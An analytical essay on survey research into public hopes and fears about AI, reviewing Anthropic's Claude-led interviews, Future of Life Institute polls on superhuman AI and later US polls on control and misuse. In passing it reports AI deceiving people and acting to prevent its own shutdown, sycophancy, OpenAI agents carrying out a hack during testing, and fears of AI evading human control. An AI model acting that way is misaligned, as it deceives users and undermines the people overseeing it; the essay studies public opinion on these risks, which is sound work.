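Moreira and colleagues identify "three types of control" in the views of the influencers who come closest to the public: aligning AI with human values, making its decisions transparent, and keeping power out of the hands of a few. None of these is about AI escaping human control. Aligning AI with human values is close to the benevolent-design view, and keeping power from a few is about controlling people. The researchers still repeat in their discussion that the public fears losing control of AI.

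Up to about one participant in seven spontaneously mentioned a fear of uncontrollable AI, and people wrote about jobs almost three times as often. Participants as a group gave human oversight high priority when they saw it on a list. The abstract overstates these findings by presenting uncontrollable AI as the public's defining fear.

The claim about influencers is weaker still. Jobs were their most common theme too, with 13 mentions, followed by privacy with 12 and irresponsible use with 11. The irresponsible use theme includes calls for regulation from both influencers and members of the public, so the two groups differ less than the abstract implies. Moreira and colleagues add that the influencers emphasise regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from their interest in making money, but they did not measure motives. The *Time* list also includes academics and artists, many of whom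 have no AI company to protect.

### Subtracting fear from hope

Moreira and colleagues also calculated how hopeful the public was overall. According to their text, they subtracted each person's fear rating from the same person's hope rating and averaged the results over all *N* people:

hopefulness = (1 / *N*) × Σ(hope − fear).

The scale runs from −10 (all fear) to 10 (all hope), and the average was 0.8. But the equation printed in the paper subtracts hope from fear, which would reverse the scale. If the scores had been calculated that way, 0.8 would mean that people were slightly more fearful than hopeful.

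The printed equation is probably a slip, because the caption of their score chart also says that positive values mean more hope. Other inconsistencies make it harder to be sure. Men are less hopeful than women in the results but more hopeful in the discussion. Older people are also less hopeful in the results, but the discussion describes them as more optimistic than earlier research would suggest, at least about health care. A reversed sign can't explain all this, since people who know little about AI are less hopeful in both places. The researchers have released their data, so anyone can check.

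Even with the sign settled, an average close to zero is hard to interpret. Someone who rates both hope and fear at 9 scores 0, as does someone who rates both at 1 because she never thinks about AI. A population split between enthusiasts and pessimists could also average 0.8. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at hope and fear in the same person, as Anthropic did in its 80,508 interviews.

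Americans who think AI has high benefits for society are about as likely as adults overall to think it has high risks. In Pew's ratings, 25 percent of Americans rated the benefits as high, and 15 percent rated both the benefits and the risks as high. So about 60 percent of the people who see high benefits also see high risks, compared with 57 percent of all adults.

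## Hope and fear in the same person: 80,508 interviews

Pew asked about AI's benefits and risks in general, so its ratings can't show whether a person hopes for and fears the same thing. Anthropic used its own AI to interview users of Claude.ai, its chatbot service, about their hopes and fears. During one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with an account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, concludes that hope and alarm were present together in each person rather than dividing people into camps. The evidence for this is fairly good for everyday uses of AI but much weaker for views on benevolent design and loss of control.

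### How the interviews worked

The interviewer was a version of Claude with instructions to hold a conversation. Anthropic explains that Claude drafts an interview guide, human researchers revise it, and Claude then talks to each participant in that person's own language. There were four main questions:

1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you had a magic wand, what would AI do for you?
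3. Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision?
4. Could people develop AI in ways that go against your vision or your values?

Claude based its follow-up questions on each person's answers. A software developer who published a transcript as *anthropic research subject #80,508* wanted AI to handle research and planning. When Claude asked what that would make possible, the developer said they wanted to be "the conductor of the symphony". Many other people first mentioned productivity, then said they wanted more time with their families when Claude asked what the productivity was for.

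Claude also sorted the transcripts, giving each person one main hope but as many concerns as they raised, 2.3 on average. The percentages for hopes and concerns therefore aren't comparable. Someone who wanted AI to answer her email and to cure cancer counted under only one of those hopes, but under every concern she raised.

### The worries about control

The two most common worries were practical ones about unreliable AI (26.7 percent) and damage to jobs and the economy (22.3 percent). The concerns below relate more directly to benevolent design, loss of control or misuse.

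| Concern | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive, people having to use AI against their will |
| Governance | 14.7% | Missing laws, unclear liability, too little democratic oversight |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Mass surveillance, exploitation of data, authoritarian control |
| Malicious use | 13.0% | Hacking, fraud, weapons |
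| Over-restriction | 11.7% | Excessive safety measures, paternalistic filters |
| Sycophancy | 10.8% | AI that agrees too readily and encourages delusions |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | Uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned AI, human extinction |
| No concern | about 11% | |

Of the thirteen main concerns in Anthropic's interviews, existential risk is the closest to the loss-of-control view, and it was the rarest. The wording of the question probably made it less common. People had to say what would go against their own vision, which for most of them was about work, time, money or personal growth, and extinction is not the first threat to those goals that comes to mind. Pew asked people who thought AI's risks to *society* were high why they thought so, and 17 percent mentioned control.

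The autonomy category is much larger but mixes several fears. The developer who wanted to be a conductor was worried about losing control of a piece of work. This person disliked tools that rewrite a user's instructions, and asked what the point of being there was if AI would do "what it wants". The remark sounds like fear of runaway AI, but the developer doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence at all.

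Malicious use came up almost twice as often as existential risk, but this doesn't show that people worry more about misuse. Some of the fears counted under surveillance are also about misuse, and some of those counted under autonomy are about AI acting on its own. Between 13.1 and 26.1 percent of people mentioned malicious use or surveillance, and between 21.9 and 28.6 percent mentioned autonomy or existential risk. These ranges overlap, and the exact figures depend on how many people raised both concerns in each pair.

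Over-restriction and sycophancy are both complaints about the character that developers give an AI, and one person can make both. In *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*, @austegard.com objected in a single answer to ChatGPT's flattery, the corporate caution of Google's Gemini and the censorship of Chinese models. He wanted an AI that was "caring, curious, gutsy, ethical" and had no commercial motive. He expressed this wish, which is close to the benevolent-design view, when asked what could go wrong. None of Anthropic's nine categories of hope describes an AI with good values, so a wish like his appears in the figures mainly as a complaint.

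### Regional differences

Concerns about who controls AI were more common in the West than in East Asia. Governance came up in 18 percent of interviews in North America and 19 percent in Oceania, compared with 12 percent in East Asia. Seventeen percent of Western Europeans worried about surveillance and privacy, but only 7 percent of East Asians did. East Asians were more concerned than average about losing the ability to think (18 percent) and losing meaning (13 percent). Anthropic sums this up as Westerners worrying about who owns and controls AI and East Asians worrying about what it does to the person using it. The gap on surveillance supports that reading better than the smaller gap on governance.

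In Sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia and South Asia, 17 or 18 percent of interviewees had no concerns, about twice the share in North America and Western Europe. Interviewees in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Latin America also tended to mention existential risk less. Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries often see new technology as a way to get ahead, and that AI has not yet reached many of their jobs. It adds that Claude's users are probably early adopters. Where few people use Claude, those who do may be especially unlike the rest of the population, so part of the regional difference may come from who had a Claude account in each region.

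The worldwide percentages reflect Western views more heavily, because North America and Western Europe supplied about 38,000 of the interviews and Sub-Saharan Africa about 2,000.

### Counting the people who mention both

To study hope and fear together, Anthropic chose five pairs in which the same ability of AI can help or harm. Claude recorded everyone who discussed either side in any depth, at any point in the interview, and whether they had seen it first-hand or only expected it. (Because this count covers the whole interview, unreliability has a higher share here than in the list of concerns.)

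| Benefit | Mentioned it | Had seen it | Harm | Mentioned it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Losing the ability to think | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | Illusory time savings | 18% | 17% |
| Economic empowerment | 28% | 19% | Economic displacement | 18% | 4% |

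Emotional support has the strongest link. If mentioning support had nothing to do with mentioning dependence, the share of people who mentioned both would be the product of the two shares:

0.16 × 0.12 = 0.019, or 1.9 percent.

Anthropic reports that the two occurred together three times as often as they would if they were unrelated. That works out to about 5.8 percent, or some 4,600 people. With that overlap, 16 + 12 − 5.8 = 22.2 percent would have mentioned at least one side, which matches the 22 percent Anthropic reports. If the two were unrelated, it would have been about 26 percent.

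About 36 percent of the people who talked about emotional support also talked about dependence, compared with about 7 percent of everyone else. Even in this pair, which had the strongest link, 64 percent of those who mentioned the benefit did not mention the matching harm, so "within each person" is too strong a description.

Across the five pairs, people mentioned both sides 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as expected by chance. These ratios are hard to compare because the maximum possible ratio is lower for common topics. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time, so the ratio for that pair could not exceed 2, even if everyone who mentioned illusory savings had also mentioned real ones. The ratio for emotional support could have reached about 6.

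Correlations make a fairer comparison. The average for the five pairs was +0.25, and the figures for emotional support imply about +0.32. The economic pair had the weakest correlation, at +0.16. It was still positive, so the two groups overlapped more than chance would predict, although Anthropic writes that in this case "the groups diverge". If optimists and pessimists formed separate camps, the correlation would be negative. About 28 percent of people who mentioned economic empowerment also mentioned displacement, compared with about 14 percent of those who didn't.

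A second analysis of the interviews, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), helps explain the overlap. Among people whose work AI had not slowed down, those it had sped up more were more likely to see a threat to their own jobs. An accountant benefits from a tool that does two hours' work in fifteen minutes, but may also wonder how long anyone will need accountants. People whom AI had slowed down were worried too, including artists and writers who found it too rigid to help with their own work but expected it to make that work harder to sell.

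Someone who mentions both sides isn't always torn. Teachers and other educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to have seen AI weaken people's thinking, presumably their students'. A teacher who learns a lot from AI but sees it weaken her pupils' thinking is counted on both sides, though she may have no doubts about using it herself. The ambivalence is more personal for an Israeli lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts and asks, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?"

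### Whether the method created the pattern

The fourth question leads people to connect their hopes and fears. Someone whose vision is an AI companion has to think about what would spoil it, and becoming dependent on the companion is an obvious answer. Claude could also make the connection itself. In *Interview with Claude* (2025), a transcript published by another participant, Claude asks "how do you reconcile that vision with these harms". This participant had already described the harms, but the same kind of question could lead others to mention a hope or fear they would have left out. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, note that Anthropic did not disclose the instructions behind the follow-up questions, which makes it difficult for outsiders to judge how much Claude prompted people.

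Anthropic concedes that asking about hopes first may have led people to dwell on the tensions and on the positive side. It argues that if the structure of the interview explained the pattern, the link would be about equally strong in all five pairs, but the ratios range from 1.6 to 3.0. This argument isn't convincing, because the ratios have different ceilings and a single question can easily make people think of the matching harm more for one hope than for another.

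Its other reply is better. People who were excited about emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about someone preventing them from having it, though enthusiasts might be expected to defend the use they care about. Either worry would have answered the fourth question, so the question alone doesn't explain why they worried more about dependence.

Some people also talk more, and a long interview is likely to touch on more of everything. In a simple model of this, half the respondents raise every topic at 1 + *d* times the average rate and the other half at 1 − *d* times. People then mention any two unrelated topics together 1 + *d*² times as often as chance would predict. Reaching 1.6 requires *d* = 0.77, so the talkative half would have to raise each topic almost eight times as often as the quiet half. The ratio cannot exceed 2 in this model, so talkativeness alone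 is a poor explanation for the tripling.

Claude sorted the answers, which adds another uncertainty. If it tended to read fear into hesitantly expressed hopes, it would create some of the overlap. In the economic analysis, Anthropic warns that details Claude inferred from context may be wrong and that the counts cover only what people happened to mention. It recommends checking the findings with surveys that ask about these topics directly.

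Cotter and colleagues object more broadly that an AI has no life experience and cannot reflect on how its presence affects the conversation, so it collects data without understanding what people's experiences mean to them. This is a serious objection to calling the project qualitative research, but it matters less for counting how often two topics come up together. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a separate study of the method, found that respondents rated AI-led interviews as broadly comparable to a conventional survey, and that the interviews brought out reasoning that fixed questions missed. But people can be comfortable with an interviewer that leads them, so these ratings don't rule out prompting.

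### The people who weren't interviewed

With 80,508 respondents, the margin of error from chance alone is about 0.3 percentage points. Selection bias is a larger problem, because everyone interviewed had a Claude account and chose to take part. Sixty-seven percent were positive about AI overall. People who see only danger in AI have little reason to open an account, so Anthropic may have failed to find a camp of them because they were outside its sample.

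The absence of people who don't use AI can also create a link between hope and fear. Imagine 100 people, of whom 25 feel only hope, 25 only fear, 25 both and 25 neither, so that hope and fear are unrelated. Suppose 20 of those who feel only fear refuse to use AI. Of the remaining 80, 50 are hopeful and 30 are afraid. Chance would predict that about 19 are both, but 25 are. The ratio of the actual number to the predicted one has risen from 1 to 1.33, though nobody's feelings have changed. If 20 of the people who feel neither also stay away, the ratio falls back to 1. Both groups are probably scarce among Claude's users, and the interviews can't show which absence has the larger effect.

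In Pew's random sample, people who rated AI's benefits high were hardly more likely than adults overall to rate its risks high. This suggests that hope and fear are close to unrelated in the wider public, although Pew's general questions may hide links between particular hopes and fears. The result is still evidence against the idea that people divide into hopeful and fearful camps, but it doesn't support the strong link between hope and fear that Anthropic describes. Anthropic's own survey of 52,000 Americans also included people who aren't its customers.

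Anthropic also has a stake in the results. It was studying its own customers with its own product, and it says it uses the December interviews to improve its models and services. Some people may be more polite about Claude when they are talking to Claude. A company that sells AI would also presumably prefer ambivalent customers to a hostile public. Anthropic did publish harsh complaints about its product, including one from an American who said Claude had reinforced a distorted view of family problems.

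### From companionship to superintelligence

None of the five pairs matched the hope that AI will have good values with the fear of losing control of it. The nearest categories are the hope that AI will transform society, for example by curing diseases or ending poverty, which was the main hope of 9.4 percent of respondents, and existential risk, which 6.7 percent raised. If the two were unrelated, about 0.6 percent would have both. Applying the ratios from the five pairs would raise that to between 1.0 and 1.9 percent, but this is only an illustration. Because Claude recorded one hope per person, the 9.4 percent leaves out people who wanted a better society but wanted something else more. The category also doesn't measure hope for AI with good values, since an AI with no good values of its own could cure diseases under human orders.

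Benefit and harm were more strongly correlated in people's experiences of AI than in their expectations. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, reports average correlations from the study's appendix of +0.20 for experiences and +0.07 for expectations. The essay infers that people discover AI's downsides by using it, although a single interview cannot show which came first. Nobody has lived with a benevolent superintelligence or lost control to a hostile one, so any correlation between expecting the first and expecting the second may well be closer to +0.07.

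The more someone relies on AI for comfort, the more she risks becoming dependent on it. By contrast, someone who is confident that developers can make AI good has less reason to expect it to turn on people, so different people would tend to hold these two views. The same person could still both want good values in AI and fear losing control of it, if she wants those values built in because she expects AI to become uncontrollable. One American software engineer connected the two in a comment that Anthropic prints under existential risk: "If you build superintelligence without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up."

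## Reasons to build it and reasons not to: a 2025 survey on superhuman AI

Anthropic's interviews paired hopes and fears about everyday uses of AI, but not about superintelligence. A survey for the Future of Life Institute came closer to doing that by asking the same people about both the benefits of "superhuman AI" and the danger of losing control of it. The Future of Life Institute (2017) had let any website visitor choose among twelve futures, but for this survey it commissioned Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, to question 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

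Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the firm reached people by text message and through a panel, selected all of them at random and weighted the answers to match the population. The stated margin of error is 2.2 points. The true uncertainty may be larger, because a random draw from a panel gives a probability sample only if the panel's operator also recruited its members at random.

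### What respondents read and rated

Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts at many tasks, such as treating patients or running a company's strategy for years. They also read about superhuman AI, which significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Examples included solving centuries-old problems in mathematics and philosophy, planning that can "outmaneuver human organizations", and designing even better AI. Both descriptions named companies trying to build the technology and mentioned that proponents expect benefits while critics warn of risks.

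For each kind of AI, respondents rated a list of benefits as good or bad reasons to develop it and a list of risks as good or bad reasons not to. For expert-level AI, 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to build it, but only 57 percent said the same of creating new institutions for cooperation. For superhuman AI, between 61 and 66 percent called each of the six risks a good reason not to build it. Loss of control and human extinction tied for the highest at 66 percent, followed by the replacement of human decision-making and the concentration of power at 65 percent. These differences are too small to show which risk people consider most important.

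Twenty-three percent of respondents called loss of control a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI, and the same share said this about extinction. Some of them presumably think the danger is remote or worth accepting. Others may have misread the scale, because a person who thinks extinction would be very bad could easily tick "very bad" without noticing that the question was about a reason *not* to build.

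The rating also doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, since someone can think it improbable and still consider it an excellent reason not to build something. Nor does it measure how pressing the danger feels. Lakshya Jain, director of political data at the magazine The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who don't see its impact in their own lives.

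### How many people hold both

For superhuman AI, 67 percent called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build it, and 66 percent called AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to. Out of every 100 adults, that makes 133 endorsements. Nobody can supply more than two, so at least 33 people must have supplied both. In general,

both = *A* + *B* − 100 + neither,

where *A* and *B* are the percentages who accept each reason and "neither" is the percentage who accept neither. The minimum of 33 assumes that everybody accepted at least one. If 10 percent accepted neither, perhaps because they were unsure about the whole subject, the overlap would be 43 percent. It cannot exceed 66 percent, the smaller of the two shares.

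The same calculation works for expert-level AI, where the top risk was systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways. It also works within the three groups that Bryson Gillette formed by testing people's knowledge of AI.

| | All adults | High knowledge | Moderate knowledge | Low knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Superhuman AI:** solving scientific challenges is a good reason to build it | 67% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
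| Loss of control is a good reason not to | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Minimum who accept both | 33% | 46% | 33% | 11% |
| **Expert-level AI:** curing diseases is a good reason to build it | 83% | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Systems pursuing goals harmfully is a good reason not to | 64% | 72% | 62% | 56% |
| Minimum who accept both | 47% | 63% | 45% | 24% |

These minimums count only people who accept both reasons in that pair. Someone who hopes superhuman AI will end scarcity but fears it will destroy humanity is just as torn, but may not be among the 33 percent.

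So at least a third of adults accept both the benefit and the risk, and don't fit into a hopeful camp or a fearful one. If the overlap is that small, the other two-thirds could fit, with 34 percent accepting only the benefit and 33 percent only the risk, which would be a fairly divided public. If the two answers were unrelated, about 44 percent would accept both (0.67 × 0.66). A table that cross-classified each person's two answers would show the actual overlap.

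Someone who accepts both a reason to build superhuman AI and a reason not to build it does not necessarily hold both the benevolent-design and the loss-of-control views, because none of the benefits listed in the survey was about AI having good aims.

### Building it only when people can control it

Respondents also said whether and how companies should develop superhuman and expert-level AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the breakdown of answers for superhuman AI, and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports it for expert-level AI.

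| Preferred course | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| Answers that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Bryson Gillette calls the first two groups "not bought in", but many of these people see good reasons to build the technology. Since 83 percent of adults consider curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI and 57 percent are not bought in, at least 40 percent must be in both groups. For superhuman AI, 67 percent consider solving scientific challenges a good reason, and the minimum overlap with those not bought in is 31 percent. The 30 percent who would never build superhuman AI may not overlap with that 67 percent at all, because the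 two figures add up to less than 100.

People who give the conditional answer take loss of control seriously enough to want development delayed, but accept that developers might one day get the design right. Geoffrey Hinton's views fit this answer well.

This answer leaves several premises open. One is whether anybody can instil good aims in such a machine. A respondent who in effect means "never", because they think this is impossible, can give the same answer as one who means "soon", because they expect a solution next year. The condition also combines control with safety, though an AI could have one without the other. Tegmark's protector god might be safe, but nobody controls it, while a hostile AI in a secure cage would be under control only until the cage failed. Read literally, the answer rules out a benevolent AI that people cannot overrule, but there is no way to know how many respondents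 read it that way.

It is also hard to confirm that an AI system is safe before it exists, because testers would have to rely on theory or on weaker systems. Drug companies have an easier job because they can make a drug and test it before they sell it. About three-quarters of respondents supported regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment", which would let companies build the system first. That would offer little protection if the danger begins during testing. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they carried out their hack in July 2026.

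Sixty-seven percent of respondents expected companies to develop superhuman AI, while 23 percent expected technical limits or governments to prevent it. The most common expectation was that it would be developed with minimal safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five years. These answers show doubt that developers will choose to do the work of making AI benevolent, which is the third premise of the benevolent-design view. People can have this doubt and still believe that developers are able to do it.

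Respondents preferred international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide on development, and ranked AI companies fourth. But those with low knowledge scores ranked the companies first, so two people who both want confirmation may disagree about who they would accept it from.

The 30 percent who would never build superhuman AI may have a moral objection, or may doubt that anyone will ever make it safe. Asking whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits helps separate these motives. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked 2,519 adults this in October 2025, 49.5 percent disagreed. That question was about AI in general, and asking it about superhuman AI would show how many opponents safety research could ever satisfy.

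### Tested knowledge and claimed knowledge

Bryson Gillette scored people on how well they judged 16 statements about what current AI can do. About 24 percent were high scorers, with at least 12 right, and 15 percent were low scorers, with 7 or fewer right. Seventy-seven percent of high scorers considered loss of control a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52 percent of low scorers. The groups had roughly 480 and 300 people, respectively, which gives the 25-point gap a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

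The test partly measured belief in the dangers of AI, so the link between higher scores and worry doesn't necessarily show that learning about AI makes people more worried. Two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and fewer than half of respondents got either right. Anyone who believed these two things scored higher and also had a reason to fear losing control.

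Low scorers were also less likely to accept reasons of any kind, which may reflect uncertainty or careless clicking. But they were only 10 points less likely than high scorers to accept the scientific benefit as a good reason, so this general tendency probably can't explain the whole gap on loss of control.

People who *say* they know a lot about AI lean the other way. Of those who wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, 36 percent claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 42 percent used AI daily. This group was also disproportionately young, male and employed in technology. Yet people who scored high on the test were less likely to be in it than those who scored low (13 percent compared with 23 percent). Overconfidence could explain this, or some respondents may have answered carelessly, claiming expertise and then failing the test. People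 in the industry may also have a financial interest in development, regardless of how much they know.

Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support more than one. Unrestricted development was supported by 52 percent of people who work in AI and 39 percent of low scorers, although low scorers' second most popular approach was an immediate pause until safety is proven. Among all adults, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 percent supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development later. Some may also have agreed with any approach that sounded cautious, or with whatever they read.

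### The sponsor's stake and the wording

The institute released the poll alongside its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The statement's conditions closely resemble those in the survey's conditional answer, so the 64 percent who chose that answer or "never" served as evidence for the campaign. Transformer, which reported the results, disclosed that the institute donates to its publisher. This is a reason to check how the institute described the numbers, though it doesn't make them false.

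Fortune (2025) quotes Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure appears to come from subtracting the 5 percent who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The 95 percent therefore includes everyone who was unsure or ambiguous, and the roughly 11 percent who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. The institute describes the 5 percent as supporters of the status quo, although "normal business processes" fits the status quo at least as well.

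The low scorers' answers show how much the 5 percent figure depends on the question. If low scorers make up 15 percent of the sample and 39 percent of them support unrestricted development, those supporters alone are nearly 6 percent of adults. People could support several approaches when they rated each one, but had to pick only one when asked how development should proceed.

Other pollsters also find that a minority favors speed, though its size varies. Gallup found that 9 percent of adults would develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer safety rules, while 80 percent would keep the rules even if development slowed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about 20 percent of voters preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Mentioning a rival probably raised support for speed, but the polls differ in other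 ways too.

In the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre sums up the public's view of the AI now in development as "they think it's unacceptable". "Not yet" would more accurately describe the view of the third of adults who would accept superhuman AI on conditions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describes it in the same press release as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense, which is closer to what those adults chose.

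The description of superhuman AI may have pushed answers towards caution. Respondents read that many AI researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to happen quickly, "potentially within months or even weeks", as systems speed up their own improvement. This forecast is contested, and it is central to the case for fearing loss of control. Respondents then judged risks that included systems improving beyond human intervention. But the description also promised "enormous benefits".

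Few respondents seem to have accepted the forecast, since Bryson Gillette found that few expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. The forecast could still have made the danger more vivid. The share answering "never" rose from 17 to 30 percent between the two kinds of AI, but the abilities described changed along with the forecast, so the survey cannot show what caused the rise. Including the forecast for only a random half of respondents would have isolated its effect.

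### How the alternative changes the answer

Later polls asked about similar restrictions in different words, and support for them ranged from about a fifth to more than four-fifths.

| Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,004 likely voters, February 2026 | Prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed |
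| 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| The same June poll | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% chose the ban, 17% no regulation |
| The same June poll | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory guardrails | 21% chose the ban, 66% guardrails |

The February figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), which tested the institute's own wording for a prohibition. Another 24 percent were unsure about the prohibition, compared with 14 percent for a statement that operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly, so people evidently find a shutdown requirement easier to endorse.

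The June results come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of opt-in online panels. Both comparisons offered the same temporary ban, which would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails rather than no regulation. The institute's accompanying report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), interprets the 63 percent as more a refusal to leave AI unregulated than a call for prohibition. That seems right, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly describes Americans as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

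But the guardrails option had an advantage because its description included safeguards to prevent AI "from evading human control", which assumes that such safeguards exist. The benevolent-design and loss-of-control views leave that uncertain. Respondents who are offered working safeguards have little reason to choose a ban. A fairer option would have described guardrails that might fail.

These figures imply that at least 48 percent of likely voters (66 + 82 − 100) would choose guardrails over the ban and also agree that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it. The two answers are consistent because the ban covered every system more powerful than today's, including many well short of superintelligence. A pollster therefore can't count conditional acceptance as support for a particular law. In a poll that did name a law, 68 percent of voters backed a bill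 by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

These polls also don't test whether people would accept a benevolent AI that they couldn't overrule. In the Future of Life Institute's February poll, 77 percent preferred a statement that AI must stay under human control, while 11 percent preferred one giving AI more independence. The reason given for independence was that "speed and scale matter", with safety coming from good engineering and quick repairs. People were choosing between control and faster progress, and neither statement described an AI with reliably good values.

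### Voters on superintelligence in autumn 2026

Bryson Gillette conducted another poll on the subject at the end of September 2026, surveying 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the poll defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent believed humans would keep little or no control over it if companies did.

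The 58 percent lies between two figures from the previous year's survey: the 30 percent who would never develop superhuman AI, and the 64 percent who would either never develop it or require confirmation first. Asked simply whether they oppose it, everyone in the first group would probably say yes, as would many of those who would accept the technology on conditions. Because the questions differed, and because the later survey covered registered voters instead of all adults, the two surveys can't show whether opposition grew in the period between them, when OpenAI's agents carried out their hack.

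The 61 percent figure is more useful because it measures what voters expect rather than whether they think a danger would be a good reason to stop. It measures belief in the last premise of the loss-of-control view, that people may be unable to stop such a machine. The question assumes the first premise by supposing that someone builds it. The figure doesn't measure belief in the middle premise, since voters could expect a superintelligence beyond human control to pursue good aims or bad ones.

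Between 19 and 58 percent of voters both oppose building superintelligence and expect people to keep little or no control over it. Another 3 to 42 percent expect little or no human control but did not say they oppose building it. They might trust the AI to behave well, think the benefits are worth the risk, or have no settled opinion. Only those who trust the AI to behave well would be accepting a benevolent AI that they could not overrule.

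## Autonomous AI or human misuse: American polls of 2025 and 2026

People who expect to lose control of a superintelligence may still be more afraid of the humans who use AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults conducted in September and published on 30 September, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents harming it. Another 12 percent had no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that they expected no harm.

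Quinnipiac draws probability samples by dialling random phone numbers. A March release with the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points. In a sample of that size, the 19-point lead for misuse would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Afraid of AI, more afraid of people

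Since 33 percent chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, at least 40 percent of adults (73 − 33) are concerned about human survival but did not choose agents. At least 25 percent (73 + 52 − 100) are concerned about survival and chose human misuse.

These people's answers are consistent, because the survival question didn't specify how AI might threaten humanity. A terrorist using AI to design a virus would be both a threat to survival and an example of misuse. Some of the 73 percent may therefore not fear losing control of AI, so it would be a mistake to report the figure as the share who do. Others may fear both loss of control and misuse but think misuse more likely.

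In the poll, people who were more worried about humans using AI to do harm outnumbered those who were more worried about rogue AI agents, but the poll didn't measure how much more worried they were. It counted someone who finds criminals slightly more frightening than rogue agents the same as someone who thinks rogue agents are a fantasy. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, therefore went beyond the results when he said they show that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm.

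The two answers also overlap. A criminal could use an AI agent that then does damage the criminal never intended. A respondent who blamed OpenAI's managers for the July hack by the company's agents could reasonably have given either answer. The poll came out before October's AI-assisted attack on company websites, so respondents had not yet heard of that misuse.

A poll that CBS News published on 18 September found that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 33 percent, which leaves out people who have that worry but fear misuse more. Quinnipiac's forced choice therefore doesn't show that the other two-thirds are unworried about autonomous AI.

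### Twenty harms on one list

An earlier and much larger survey, reported by Anthropic (2026), also put misuse ahead. It covered 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. They came from YouGov's online panel, and the researchers used quotas and weights to match the population. The margin of error from chance is only 0.6 points, but the sample is still opt-in.

Respondents chose which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. By Anthropic's count, 64 percent were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss, the most common concern. The next most common were people becoming unable to think for themselves (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent).

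More people were worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". The share worried about rogue AI must be between 25 and 50 percent, because at least a quarter of respondents were worried about each harm listed, and majorities were "not worried" about each harm outside the top three. The same limits apply to criminal use, surveillance and terrorism, so each leads rogue AI by at most 25 points.

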